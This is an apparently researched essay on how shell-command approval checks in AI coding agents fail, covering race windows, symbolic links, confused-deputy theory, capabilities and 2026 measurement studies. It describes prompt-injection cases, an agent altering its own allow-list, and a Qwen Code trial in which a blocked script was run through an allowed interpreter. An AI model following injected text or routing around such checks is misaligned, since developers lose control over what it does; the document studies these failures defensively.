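Four years later, Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, tested this kind of weakness in three systems that add checks, called wrappers, around system calls. In one of them, GSWTK, he found that 16 of the 23 available wrappers had at least one race. Some races allowed a forbidden operation, and others made the log record something that hadn't happened. An attacker in GSWTK often had between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles to interfere, or about two to five millionths of a second on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine. His attempts still succeeded every time, so a short window is poor protection against someone who can run code on the same computer.

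Watson mostly studied changes to the text of a request, which the wrapper and the kernel read from memory separately. Coding agents are more exposed to changes in what the text refers to, but his finding about timing still matters for them because approval prompts lengthen the window in which a change can happen. In a version of sudo that used one of the systems he tested, that window was over 430,000 cycles, or about 0.13 milliseconds. If an agent resolves a path, waits five seconds for the user to approve it and then looks it up again, the window is roughly 37,000 times as long. Another process would still have to interfere during those seconds, but it could be another session of the same agent switching to a different version of the project.

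Watson argued for moving the checks into the kernel, where they can hold a lock on the object until the operation finishes. Linux, FreeBSD and macOS already had interfaces for this. He claimed only that these interfaces let developers avoid the races built into wrappers, not that they would eliminate races.

### The dispute over paths and labels

Even inside the kernel, a rule can refer to a file by its path or by a label attached to the file. Linux developers argued about this in 2006 and 2007, when AppArmor's developers wanted to add their security module, whose rules use paths, to the kernel. SELinux, which was already in the kernel, uses labels.

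The main argument for labels is that names are ambiguous. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2006) argues that a path rule can apply to the wrong file when a program has a different root directory, and may not apply at all to an open file after its last remaining name is deleted. It also argues that an administrator can't work out from path rules alone which programs can reach which files. LWN's account of the 2006 Kernel Summit, a meeting of Linux developers, includes the objection that anything based on path names is inherently nondeterministic.

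Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, was among those who didn't think this should keep AppArmor out. People and programs find files by their names. A program that needs account information opens the account file at its usual path, whichever object on the disk currently holds the data. The most serious objection was that someone could get round a rule by creating a new link to a restricted program, and AppArmor responded by controlling the creation of links. Wagner (2007), in *AppArmor*, lists four arguments against adding the module, and only one is that labels are more secure than paths. The others are its overlap with SELinux, its missing controls on networking and communication between processes, and a lack of support from the maintainers of the file system code.

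Path rules and label rules can each miss a file that a coding agent opens. Many editors save a file by writing a new one and giving it the old name, and git replaces files when a developer switches branches. A rule for `secrets.env` should cover the replacement. A path rule does so automatically, but a label rule does so only if the new file gets the right label. If the file has a second hard link under another name, a label covers both names, while a path rule covers only the name it specifies. Administrators also usually assign labels by path, so label rules still depend partly on paths.

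Linux now includes both AppArmor and SELinux. AppArmor's developers say that reducing the difference between them to paths versus labels is a simplification, and that the main difference is that AppArmor policies are written from the viewpoint of an application and SELinux policies from that of the whole system. An agent's permission rules are closer to AppArmor's, since they concern what one program may do. The more important difference is between both modules and a typical command check, because the kernel applies the modules' rules when a program actually accesses the file.

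### Opening files from a fixed directory

An agent that edits files through its own code can avoid much of this trouble without a security module. It can open the project directory once, keep the descriptor and open every file relative to it. Changing the working directory then doesn't affect where these lookups start. The agent also needs to ensure that no link or parent reference leads outside the directory, which the kernel can enforce while it resolves the path.

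On Linux, the call for this is `openat2`, available since kernel 5.6. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes several limits that a program can set for each lookup. One makes the lookup fail if any step leaves the chosen directory. Another treats that directory as the root, so even an absolute link stays inside. A third refuses symbolic links anywhere in the path. If something moves during the lookup and the kernel can't verify that a parent reference (`..`) stayed inside, the call returns an error and the program can try again.

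Under the first limit, opening `theme/logo.png` in Ana's project fails because `theme` is an absolute link. Under the second, the system looks for a directory called `home` inside `website` and probably finds nothing. Refusing all links also prevents the file from being opened. The agent can read Ana's design files only if she also gives it the shared directory. That is a clearer decision than trusting whatever `theme` leads to, but she has to make it for every link of this kind.

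Developers had been trying to add restrictions like these since at least 2014, according to *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()* (Corbet, 2019). The older call ignored options it didn't recognise, so a program that asked for a restricted lookup on an old kernel would have got an unrestricted one without any error. Making the old call reject unknown options would have broken existing software, so developers added a new call. A reader of Corbet's article worried that developers would turn on the limits without thinking and break legitimate setups that depend on mounts. The manual now warns about this for both mounts and symbolic links.

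Go's standard library has offered a similar feature since version 1.24. A program opens a directory as a root and then opens files through it. The program can follow links that stay inside the root, but attempts to leave the root fail. On Unix, the root keeps referring to the same directory even if someone moves it. According to Neil, the original implementation used older system calls, and paths with many components could be much slower to open. He recommends the feature for programs such as archive extractors, which shouldn't write outside one directory, but not for programs whose users may legitimately choose any location.

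Neil also describes the limits of a root. It doesn't stop a path from crossing a mount, because creating a mount normally requires administrator rights and the design is meant to withstand only what ordinary users can do. The race remains when Go code runs on a JavaScript platform, which lacks the necessary system calls. Go's documentation adds that on Unix, changing a file's permissions, owner or timestamps through a root is still open to a race.

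Confinement to a directory also doesn't block hard links, because a file with one name inside the directory and another outside it is still inside. Nor does confinement to `website` enforce a deny rule for `website/secrets.env`. To enforce that rule, an agent can open the requested file, check whether it is the same file on disk as the denied one, and only then read from the descriptor. This check detects hard links that a comparison of paths would miss. An approval prompt can work in the same way. The agent opens the file without changing it, shows the user where the path led, and writes through the same descriptor after approval, so nobody can redirect the write by changing what the path points to while the user reads the prompt. Li's ShellPlan makes some of its checks when it opens files, and object-capability systems treat a directory handle as the permission itself. Later sections discuss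 both.

These protections cover only files that the agent opens in its own code. When the agent runs a shell command, the programs that the command starts look up paths themselves in the ordinary way. The agent can't make `npm` or a compiler use `openat2`, so the operating system has to enforce any limits on them.

### Files that the command doesn't name

A command can open files whose paths don't appear in it. `git status` contains no path, so a path rule has nothing to match. But Git searches for a repository in the working directory and then in each parent directory, and reads the configuration it finds. That configuration can set which helper programs Git runs, such as the pager, as environment variables can. The working directory therefore determines which settings a tool uses, as well as where relative paths start.

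Many development tools work this way. npm looks for the nearest `package.json`, and code formatters look for a style file in the current project. ESLint, which checks JavaScript for mistakes, can take its settings from a file that is a JavaScript program, so a command that seems only to read the code may run some of it. Developers like this because the same short command uses the right settings in every project.

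Since 2022, Git has refused by default to use a repository that belongs to another user of the computer. This helps on shared machines, but it helps an agent less because a project the developer downloaded normally belongs to the developer's account. Git also creates a new configuration file when it clones a repository, so the original author's Git settings don't usually come with the code. Neither safeguard applies to `package.json` or a formatter's settings, which are ordinary project files and are copied with the rest of the project.

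Claude Code partly addresses this problem by prompting for commands that change directory and then run git. A more general approach is to attach a directory to each approval, so that Ana could allow `npm test` in `calculator` without allowing it in `website`. The harness would have to set the working directory itself for every command, preferably from a descriptor, because a directory's name can later refer to something else. Developers with many projects would see more prompts.

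## Is an agent with a shell a confused deputy?

When Ana's agent opens `theme/logo.png`, it uses Ana's permissions, but whoever created the link chose which file it opens. When `git log` starts a pager, the pager also runs with her permissions, although someone else may have chosen it. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if someone can get it to use its authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. The term comes from an accident in the late 1970s.

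### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy describes as nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler from a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so the compiler recorded them in STAT, another file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

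SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler had a licence for SYSX, so the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

| What the compiler wrote | Who chose the file | Whose authority should have applied | Whose authority did apply |
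|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, to STAT | Tymshare | the compiler's | the compiler's |
| Debugging output, to a customer's file | the customer | the customer's | the customer's |
| Debugging output, to BILL | the customer | the customer's | the compiler's |

The operating system correctly identified the compiler, which had permission to write in SYSX. But the compiler was writing for a customer who did not have that permission, so checking the compiler's identity allowed a write that should have been refused.

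Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made on the file name. It could have refused files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. Refusing everything in SYSX wouldn't have worked either, because the directory didn't yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with access to it might legitimately want output there. A rule against BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed, and programmers might have had to change the compiler whenever the staff added one. The code for debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when the compiler received its licence, although nobody had changed it.

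Tymshare's general rules for opening files had similar problems. Every new permission created security holes in previously secure programs, and every new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its caller's. The request to open BILL would fail if the compiler selected the customer's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and not all authority concerned files. Hardy preferred to have the customer give the compiler an object capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A customer without a capability for BILL couldn't have given one to the compiler. Hardy had an interest in this solution because he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating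 system on capabilities, but the flaw he describes is convincing whether or not one accepts his solution.

### Names and authority from different parties

Hardy argues that the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) describe the same problem in terms of designation, which means indicating the resource to use. The customer designated the file, and Tymshare supplied the authority to write to it. When a program receives designation and authority separately, it can easily combine a name from one party with a permission from another.

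Miller and colleagues call authority ambient if a program exercises it without selecting it. Unix file permissions are an example. To open a file, a program supplies a path, and the system grants or refuses access without the program choosing any credentials. `git` therefore uses the same authority to open a file Ana named as to open one reached through a link in a stranger's repository.

One possible response is to check authority more often. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the design principle of complete mediation, which requires a check of authority for every access to every object. It also calls for a reliable way to identify the source of every request, and for scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check.

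Tymshare's system checked the access to BILL but attributed the request to the compiler alone. A command check typically does less, because it examines a command only once. The programs that the command starts may then open hundreds of files, and the operating system checks those accesses only against the developer's account. A saved approval for `npm test` also reuses the result of an earlier check.

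*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to decide where in an agent to put these checks. Rules about low-level actions, such as clicks, are brittle, while rules about high-level intentions may be impossible to enforce. The right permissions also depend on the task. An agent that has to comment on a bug report needs to write to the comment box, but an agent that has to summarise the same report doesn't. Shell commands raise a similar problem. The text `npm test` indicates what the command is for but not which files it will open, and the kernel, which receives every request to open a file, has no information about the purpose.

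### The model and the approved program

The model in a coding agent is one possible deputy. The harness lets it act with the developer's permissions, but much of the text it reads comes from other people. If a comment in an issue tracker leads the model to publish a private file, the comment's author has in effect used the developer's authority.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences between this situation and Hardy's. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output, not as an explicit call to the program. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that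 the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives valid credentials and can't determine that the request came from the message.

The third difference makes the model harder to repair than the compiler. Hardy's customer entered a file name where the compiler expected one, whereas an injected instruction is in material that the model was supposed to treat as information. An agent can't ignore every instruction in such material because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. They would separate harmful instructions from useful ones by their source and by how much they change the task, but current agents have little reliable information about the source.

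The approved program is the other possible deputy. `git`, `npm` or a compiler runs with the developer's authority, but links, variables and configuration files partly control what it does. This case is much closer to Hardy's compiler, because the program runs as written and usually has no information about who set the variable or created the link. Making the model more resistant to injection wouldn't solve this problem, since the model may propose an ordinary `git log` for a good reason.

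One attack can involve both deputies, the model and the command check. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw that let Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, modify its own settings file. Injected text could lead the model to add commands to the allow-list in that file, and the command check would then apply a list that an attacker had influenced. The researchers recommend requiring human approval before agents change such files.

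This is one of eleven attacks in their study. They classify all eleven as failures of secure information flow, but only a few as failures of complete mediation. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general. Still, the cases suggest that checking more often won't be enough if the checks don't account for where a request came from.

### How well each channel fits

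Execution state can change a command's effect in several ways, and only some of them closely resemble the accident at Tymshare.

| Channel | Who determines the target | Resemblance to Hardy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a forbidden file | whoever created the link | close |
| Setting that names a helper program | whoever wrote the setting | close until the helper starts |
| Program substituted through the search path | whoever changed the path or the program | partial |
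| Changed test script | whoever edited the script | weak |
| Wrong working directory by accident | the agent | very weak |

A link to a forbidden file fits the confused deputy pattern best. In Wiz's tests of coding assistants, a link in the repository pointed to a file outside the project, and the assistant used the developer's authority to write to that file, which the repository's author couldn't have done directly. The Tymshare case differs because the operating system there could have refused the request by applying the customer's permissions. Ana's operating system has no basis for refusing her agent, because the agent runs under her account and her deny rule exists only in the harness.

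If a variable or configuration file names git's pager, git is a deputy that starts a program someone else chose. The pager then also runs with the developer's authority. A malicious pager does what its author wanted, so it is a Trojan horse rather than a confused deputy. A Trojan horse is a program that appears useful but harms the person who runs it. Hardy calls Trojan horses the companion problem, because anyone who runs a program on such a system gives it their authority.

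A substituted program is partly a failure to identify the deputy. If the search path leads `python` to a stranger's program, the program that the developer approved never runs. One could call the shell the deputy, since it uses the developer's authority to start a program that somebody else designated. But a full path or a digest can help identify the right interpreter, and neither would have helped Tymshare, whose customers were already running the right compiler.

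The resemblance to a confused deputy is even weaker when a test script has been changed, because the developer asked npm to run whatever the project defines as its tests, and npm did so. When an agent clears `build` in the wrong project by accident, there may be no second party. Tracking who made each request wouldn't prevent that accident, but tying the command to a particular directory could.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), offer a formal test that helps to separate these cases. They define a small programming language in which a deputy's code runs alongside an attacker's. Let v(a, r) be the final value in memory location r when the attacker runs program a. The deputy is safe if, for every location r that the attacker wants to change and every a, at least one of these conditions holds:

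1. v(a, r) = v(b, r) for every other attacker program b, so the attacker has no control over r.
2. The attacker could put the value v(a, r) in r using only their own authority, so they don't need a deputy.

BILL fails both conditions, because the customer could influence what the compiler wrote to it and had no permission to write to it directly. In this model, capabilities prevent the attack because the customer can't pass on a capability for a file they aren't allowed to write. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation.

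But capabilities don't prevent attacks through implicit designation, in which the attacker influences what the deputy writes using a capability it already has. The researchers prove that capabilities would stop every attack if neither the deputy's code nor its initial memory contained a capability for a sensitive location that the attacker can't write. They call these restrictions extremely strong. For example, code that calculates a bill must write to the billing file, and the result must depend on the customer's program. Designers can exempt such code from the test, but then the test no longer protects it.

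For a coding agent, the link is explicit designation, so capabilities are a promising remedy. If text leads the model to introduce a bug into a file it is supposed to edit, that is implicit influence, and a capability for that file wouldn't prevent it. Similarly, a capability wouldn't prevent the influence of a variable that changes only the contents of a program's normal output. The formal model covers writing but not reading, so its proofs don't apply to an agent that leaks a secret.

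### What researchers now mean by a confused deputy

Current definitions disagree about whether Ana's agent is a confused deputy. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem by the user's missing permission. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, each containing a source and a resource it may access. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for an authenticated user and

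(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. They treat indirect prompt injection as a separate violation, which requires both an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task.

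By this definition, an agent that follows a link to Ana's private file is not a confused deputy, because Ana has permission to open the file herself. The definition suits a company assistant with more access than the people who use it. Running that assistant with the permissions of the employee using it would solve the problem, but the same fix wouldn't help Ana, because her agent already runs with her permissions.

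Other definitions would count her agent as a confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to an agent that has legitimate authority when injected content steers it towards an attacker's goal. *DelegateGuard* (2026) refers to authority used for "another party or purpose". Both focus on what the model reads, but the idea extends easily to an approved program that takes instructions from a link or a variable. This broader usage is closer to Hardy's diagnosis, because he was concerned with authority from two sources, and the person who types the command needn't be one of them.

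*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls the software that runs the model's tool calls a confused deputy if it checks only that the requested tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. For example, a refund tool might check that the destination account is a text value but accept any account the model supplies. The model then determines both the action and whether it is authorised.

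### An audit of three agent frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. He found that none of them, by default, checked the argument values of every call and refused calls that failed the check. All three limited which tools an agent could use. He calls this capability gating, but these limits are not object capabilities.

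LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and pass it the model's arguments. Developers can add human approval, but neither framework requires it. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and can use a restricted account key, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer the model chose. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks. Mellafe Zuvic describes the gaps as defaults that developers should strengthen and doesn't claim to have found product vulnerabilities.

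To show the consequence, he gave LangChain a fixed model output requesting a change to a merchant's payout account. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a control he had written, refused the same request because the new account wasn't on the operator's list.

ScopeGate first checks that the operator's policy includes the tool. It then compares restricted arguments with lists of permitted values and checks that any payment is within a limit. Some actions also need a trusted identifier, which helps prevent a repeated request from taking effect more than once. ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error. No language model takes part in the decision, and the policy must not come from model output, even indirectly.

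None of a fixed set of 48 attempts to bypass these checks succeeded. Mellafe Zuvic also ran an adaptive test in which another model received the reasons for each refusal and tried again. Over 40 rounds, that model made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed, along with 9 malformed requests and 2 harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

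These tests are small, and ScopeGate's own author ran them. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of almost 10% at 95% confidence. The 48 fixed attempts aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a general success rate. They did expose an error in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which had accepted an amount that wasn't a valid number. The stronger reason for confidence in ScopeGate is that comparing an account number with a short list is simple enough for a reviewer to understand.

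That simplicity is harder to achieve with a shell. An account number normally identifies the same account to ScopeGate and to the payment service, but the file that a listed path refers to can change. The requirement to keep the policy away from the model therefore leaves a gap, because an agent that cannot change the list can still edit the workspace and so change which files the listed paths refer to.

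### Are access lists and capabilities equivalent?

Hardy thought that capabilities would have prevented the accident and that access lists would not. In Saltzer and Schroeder's definitions, an access control list records who may use an object. They define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named in it. A common view is that these are two ways of storing the same information. For Tymshare, that information would be:

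| | STAT | BILL | Customer's output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler's own authority | write | write | none |
| Customer | none | none | write |

An access list stores a column of this table with each file, while a simple capability system stores a row with each program or user. The permissions are the same either way, so the two systems look equivalent.

Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how permissions change and how programs refer to files. An access list for BILL points from the file to the people who may use it, so a customer or program needs a separate name to refer to BILL, and anyone can pass on that name without the permission. A capability can both refer to a file and carry permission to use it, and in an object-capability system it always does both.

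They also point out that access lists usually assign permissions to broad identities, such as user accounts, because administrators can't maintain lists of programs that start and stop all day. Capability systems can give each running program its own permissions. This matters for agents because Ana's editor, her agent and every program the agent starts may share her account. Linux security modules such as AppArmor now allow separate rules for different programs, but a rule for `git` still gives two different requests within one run the same authority.

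Separate permissions alone don't prevent confusion. Miller and colleagues compare them to keys. A compiler with one key from Tymshare and another from the customer is safe if it uses each for its intended purpose. But if it tries every key until one opens the file, it can repeat the original mistake. They therefore consider it best to make the reference and the permission inseparable.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities and access control differ. In their language, access control allows every program step that the capability rules allow, and some that they don't. Under access control, a program can store a reference that it has no right to use, whereas the capability rules prevent the program from obtaining it. Both sets of rules stop code from writing to locations that are off limits to it, so greater strictness alone doesn't make capabilities the better choice.

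Another argument against access lists, made in *ACLs Don't* (2009) from HP Laboratories, is that they can't make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. Some web attacks exploit this flaw by making a visitor's browser send a request with the visitor's authority. The same problem arises with a coding agent when a repository's author influences a command, the developer's account provides the authority, and the operating system receives only the resulting request.

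Critics thought that Miller and colleagues made capabilities look better than they were. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Frantz (2015), Jerry Leichter praised their paper but called it a polemic that "cheats a bit". He objected that it answered complaints about capabilities by pointing to extensions and new implementations. Gutmann (2015) added that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can make almost any system look good. These objections are partly valid against broad claims about practicality, which need evidence from working systems. They are weaker against the argument about Hardy's compiler, because the separation between a name and its permission directly explains the accident.

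Ana could run the agent under a separate account and use an access list to keep it away from her private files. The agent then couldn't open one of those files through a link, even if the harness missed the link. But if the agent needs a login credential to publish `website`, the list must let the agent read that credential. The list can't allow the agent to use the credential for Ana's release while forbidding its use for an upload that a stranger requested. A capability to publish only `website` would restrict the destination, but injected text could still influence what the agent publishes there.

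## How often do command checks in current agents fail?

Three studies from 2026 measured failures of command checks, but each counted something different, so a high figure in one can be compatible with a low figure in another. In ParseGap, Li counted commands that a check allowed although their effects broke the policy. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin counted deny lists that forbid one command but allow another that does the same thing. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues counted harmful effects that occurred while an agent worked on a programming task.

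### Published flaws

Li's inventory of public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 includes 171 that describe ways to bypass shell approval. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounts for 113 of them. The other 58 concern ten better-known agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

These numbers don't reliably show which agent is safest. A product collects more advisories if more people examine it and if its developers publish what they fix. The inventory is also incomplete, since it omits Zed, whose flaw with variable assignments became public in May 2026. Advisories report flaws that someone found, whether or not anyone used them against a real user. Still, the count shows that such flaws are common, since the ten agents together averaged between three and four a month.

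### Commands that the checks misjudged

Li tested the command checks of eight agents, in versions from November 2026. The eight don't include Claude Code or Cursor, and Li left out closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. Li submitted each test command to the agent's own unmodified check under a read-only policy, which permitted a list of programs for inspecting files but no lasting changes. Li also ran the command in Bash, inside an isolated container, to see whether its effects broke the policy, so commands that looked dangerous but did nothing didn't affect the figures.

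A total of 4,174 test cases from six collections broke the policy when Bash ran them. The collections included 33 attacks from earlier advisories and 55 commands that use little-known features of permitted tools. Li also tried 161 harmless read-only commands to measure how often each check would interrupt the user unnecessarily.

| Agent | Allowed, of 33 attacks from advisories | Allowed, of 55 tool-feature cases | Escalated, of 161 harmless commands |
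|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| Mistral Vibe | 12% | 36% | 17% |
| Codex CLI | 21% | 71% | 23% |
| Gemini CLI | 30% | 75% | 4% |
| OpenCode | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Roo Code | 52% | 75% | 2% |
| Cline | 64% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen Code | 64% | 85% | 2% |

The three checks that stopped the most attacks taken from advisories also interrupted harmless work the most. But more interruptions didn't always make an agent safer, since Codex CLI escalated the largest share of harmless commands and still allowed 71% of the tool-feature cases.

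Li sorts the failures into three classes. One is the misread command, where the check identifies the end of a command or the words in it differently from Bash. Two of the agents relied on the same open-source parser, and a defect in it could cause both agents' checks to miss a second command.

In the class of unexpected tool effects, the check interprets every word of the command as Bash does, but many programs people use for reading can also write a file or start another program when given certain arguments. Every check allowed some of these commands. Mistral Vibe has special rules for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 cases. Better parsing wouldn't help. An early version of Li's ShellPlan allowed 32 of the 55 because it lacked rules about each tool's arguments.

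The last class is lost confinement, in which a command has an effect that the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented. This happened in Codex CLI because an allow rule also switched off the sandbox, as OpenAI's *Rules* explains.

Li traced the failures to 17 root causes. Seven are parsing errors. Five concern tool arguments, environment variables or output sent to a file, and two concern confinement or the classification of dangerous commands. Another is an error in how one agent ranks its rules. The last two are permissive defaults for running without a user, which Li counts separately from defects.

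To test whether the gaps matter in complete products, Li had two models run test commands through the agents. With restriction rules in place, the prohibited effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and in 24 of 33 with deepseek-v4.1-flash. In six of DeepSeek's nine unsuccessful trials, the model declined to run anything, so there was no command to check. The trials show that the checks would seldom have stopped these commands. Because Li's prompts asked for the commands directly, the trials don't measure how often an attacker could persuade a model to try them.

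The failures are milder in everyday work. Li tested six of the checks, under the same read-only policy, on 1,457 shell commands from 60 recorded agent runs on real programming problems. Leaving aside routine side effects, such as git refreshing its index, about 1% of the commands that Codex CLI, Roo Code and Gemini CLI allowed broke the policy. Each agent allowed four such commands, all file edits that an explicit deny rule would have stopped. The share was 12% for OpenCode and 52% for Cline, whose check had no equivalent read-only setting. Continue allowed no commands that broke the policy, but it escalated 384 of the 564 steps that only read.

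The figures in the table are much higher than 1% because of the choice of commands. Li assembled the attack collections, partly from templates, to expose weaknesses, so the table doesn't show how likely an arbitrary dangerous command is to get through. Li also designed a competing check, so an independent repetition would be useful. The tests cover only Linux and Bash and exclude attacks that read private files. Two of the eight products, Roo Code and Continue, were no longer under development when Li reported the flaws.

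### Deny lists with other commands left open

Chen and Lin studied the rules that developers write for themselves. They collected 1,709 deny lists for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from projects on GitHub. The lists contain 13,332 rules, or about eight each.

Chen and Lin looked at the commands each list forbade and inferred what the list was meant to prevent. If a list forbade a command that prints a project's secret settings, for example, they assumed its author wanted to stop the agent from reading those settings. They then searched a standard Debian Linux system for other programs that could do the same. A language model read each program's documentation and suggested ways to perform seven kinds of file operation, such as reading, writing, copying and deleting. They ran every suggestion in a sandbox and kept only those that worked.

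Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block an operation omitted at least one equivalent command, depending on the operation. To block file reading completely, a list would need 217 more commands on average, compared with 98 for file creation, 54 for deletion and 3 for permission changes. The paper's summary gives the 217 figure for "specific operations" in general, but it applies only to reading.

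Most of the missing commands were publicly known. Among programs whose short community-written help page mentions an operation, 40.1% could be used to get around the lists, compared with 5.7% of other programs. The people who wrote the lists were more likely to miss less popular programs, and they may have left some versatile ones off on purpose. Programs that can perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for those that perform only one. Adding every such program to a deny list would also block a lot of legitimate work.

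Lists written by professional developers can miss commands too. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code. A user's allow rules can't approve these programs without a further review. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted at least one such standard program, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

The true share of incomplete lists is probably higher, because the language model can't have thought of every alternative and the study left out network access. But an incomplete list can still be useful. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list and can choose the agent's commands. A developer who forbids the usual command for deleting files may only want to stop the agent from using it carelessly, and the list can do that even if 54 other commands remain.

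### Attacks during programming tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when an agent comes across misleading material while working. They ran 2,500 trials with Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Each trial combined a legitimate programming task with material that presented a harmful action as a normal part of the job. In one task, maintenance notes described emptying a work queue as a necessary step in a repair.

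After each trial, automatic tests checked how much of the legitimate work the agent had finished and which harmful effects had occurred. The researchers compared the same tasks with a protection switched on and off, ten times each, and used one model, GLM-5.2, throughout. Averaged over the agents that allowed such a comparison, the results were:

| Protection | Agents compared | Tasks | Harmful effects, off → on | Useful work, off → on |
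|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 6 | 2 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Deny list | 4 | 2 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

Results differed widely between agents. With an allow-list, harmful effects fell from 100% to 23% in Claude Code but only from 100% to 95% in gptme. With path restrictions, which limit the files an agent may change, the average rate across the four agents was 46.9%. The restrictions stopped every tested effect in Codex CLI and gptme, but the rate in Claude Code was 39 of 40 checks with or without them, and the rate in Qwen Code hardly changed.

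In one Qwen Code trial, an allow-list check blocked an unauthorised script, but the agent later ran the script through an interpreter on the allow-list. The agent completed all the legitimate work and caused all three harmful effects the researchers were testing for. In another trial, it finished the same task without running the script, so the task didn't require it.

Deny lists did far better here than Chen and Lin's results might suggest, but the two studies are compatible. A deny list with many gaps still works if the agent doesn't look for them. GLM-5.2 was following misleading notes and often gave up when the check blocked the suggested command. An attacker who had read the list could have suggested a different command. In gptme, whose built-in deny list is always on, harmful effects still occurred in 40% of the checks, about as often as in the other agents with their lists switched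 off.

Agents did more useful work under a deny list because, in one task, the misleading notes led them to copy a signing key into a report, which made the report unacceptable. Blocking the copy protected both the key and the report.

The researchers tested deny lists and allow-lists on different tasks, so the results don't show that deny lists are better. Two tasks per list are also too few to represent programming in general, even with many repetitions, and another model might be harder to mislead or more likely to keep trying after a refusal. The comparison between settings is stronger evidence, because the task and the model stayed the same.

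### How much of this is due to execution state?

Most of these failures would occur even if the execution state were what the user expected. Li reset the workspace before each command and trusted the environment the command inherited. The published rates therefore don't cover search paths changed earlier or variables left over from previous commands. Chen and Lin used a single Debian system and looked for different commands with the same effect. In most of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, misleading text led the model to take a harmful step.

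A few of the results do concern state. One of Li's 17 root causes is accepting environment variables set at the start of a command, as in Zed's flaw. Li also found that one agent, while starting up, ran a program specified in a project's git configuration. No command check could have caught this, because the model had not yet proposed a command.

Another of Li's collections contains 28 commands that change files in the workspace, including eight that change git's own records. Under the read-only policy, the checks allowed between 14% and 96% of the 28 commands. Any command they allow can change the state in which later commands run.

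Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement. In two tasks, they altered a project's configuration so that a package installation or test run the user had asked for would also contact an outside server. This could not be seen in the text of the command. With the network open, an average of 57.1% of the harmful effects occurred, ranging from 17.5% in gptme to 100% in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Blocking the network reduced the average to 0.8%, but useful work fell from 90.9% to 66.4%, mainly because the tasks also needed the network.

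At least six public advisories concern execution state. Flaws in Cursor's and Zed's allow-lists involved environment variables. Two flaws in Claude Code, one in Amazon Q Developer and another in Cursor involved symbolic links. We can't express these six as a share of Li's 171, because Li doesn't break that total down by cause and some of the six may fall outside it.

A stricter allow-list may not help. Docker, describing research by the security company Pillar, reports that an attack using Cursor's flaw with environment variables worked even when the allow-list was empty.

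Nobody has yet measured how often a changed search path, a leftover variable or an unexpected working directory defeats a check in everyday use. Researchers could do so by running the same approved commands in many states that real projects and terminals produce, and recording how often the effects break the policy. Until then, the published failure rates mainly show how well checks handle the text of commands, and failures due to state are additional.

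### What vendors promise

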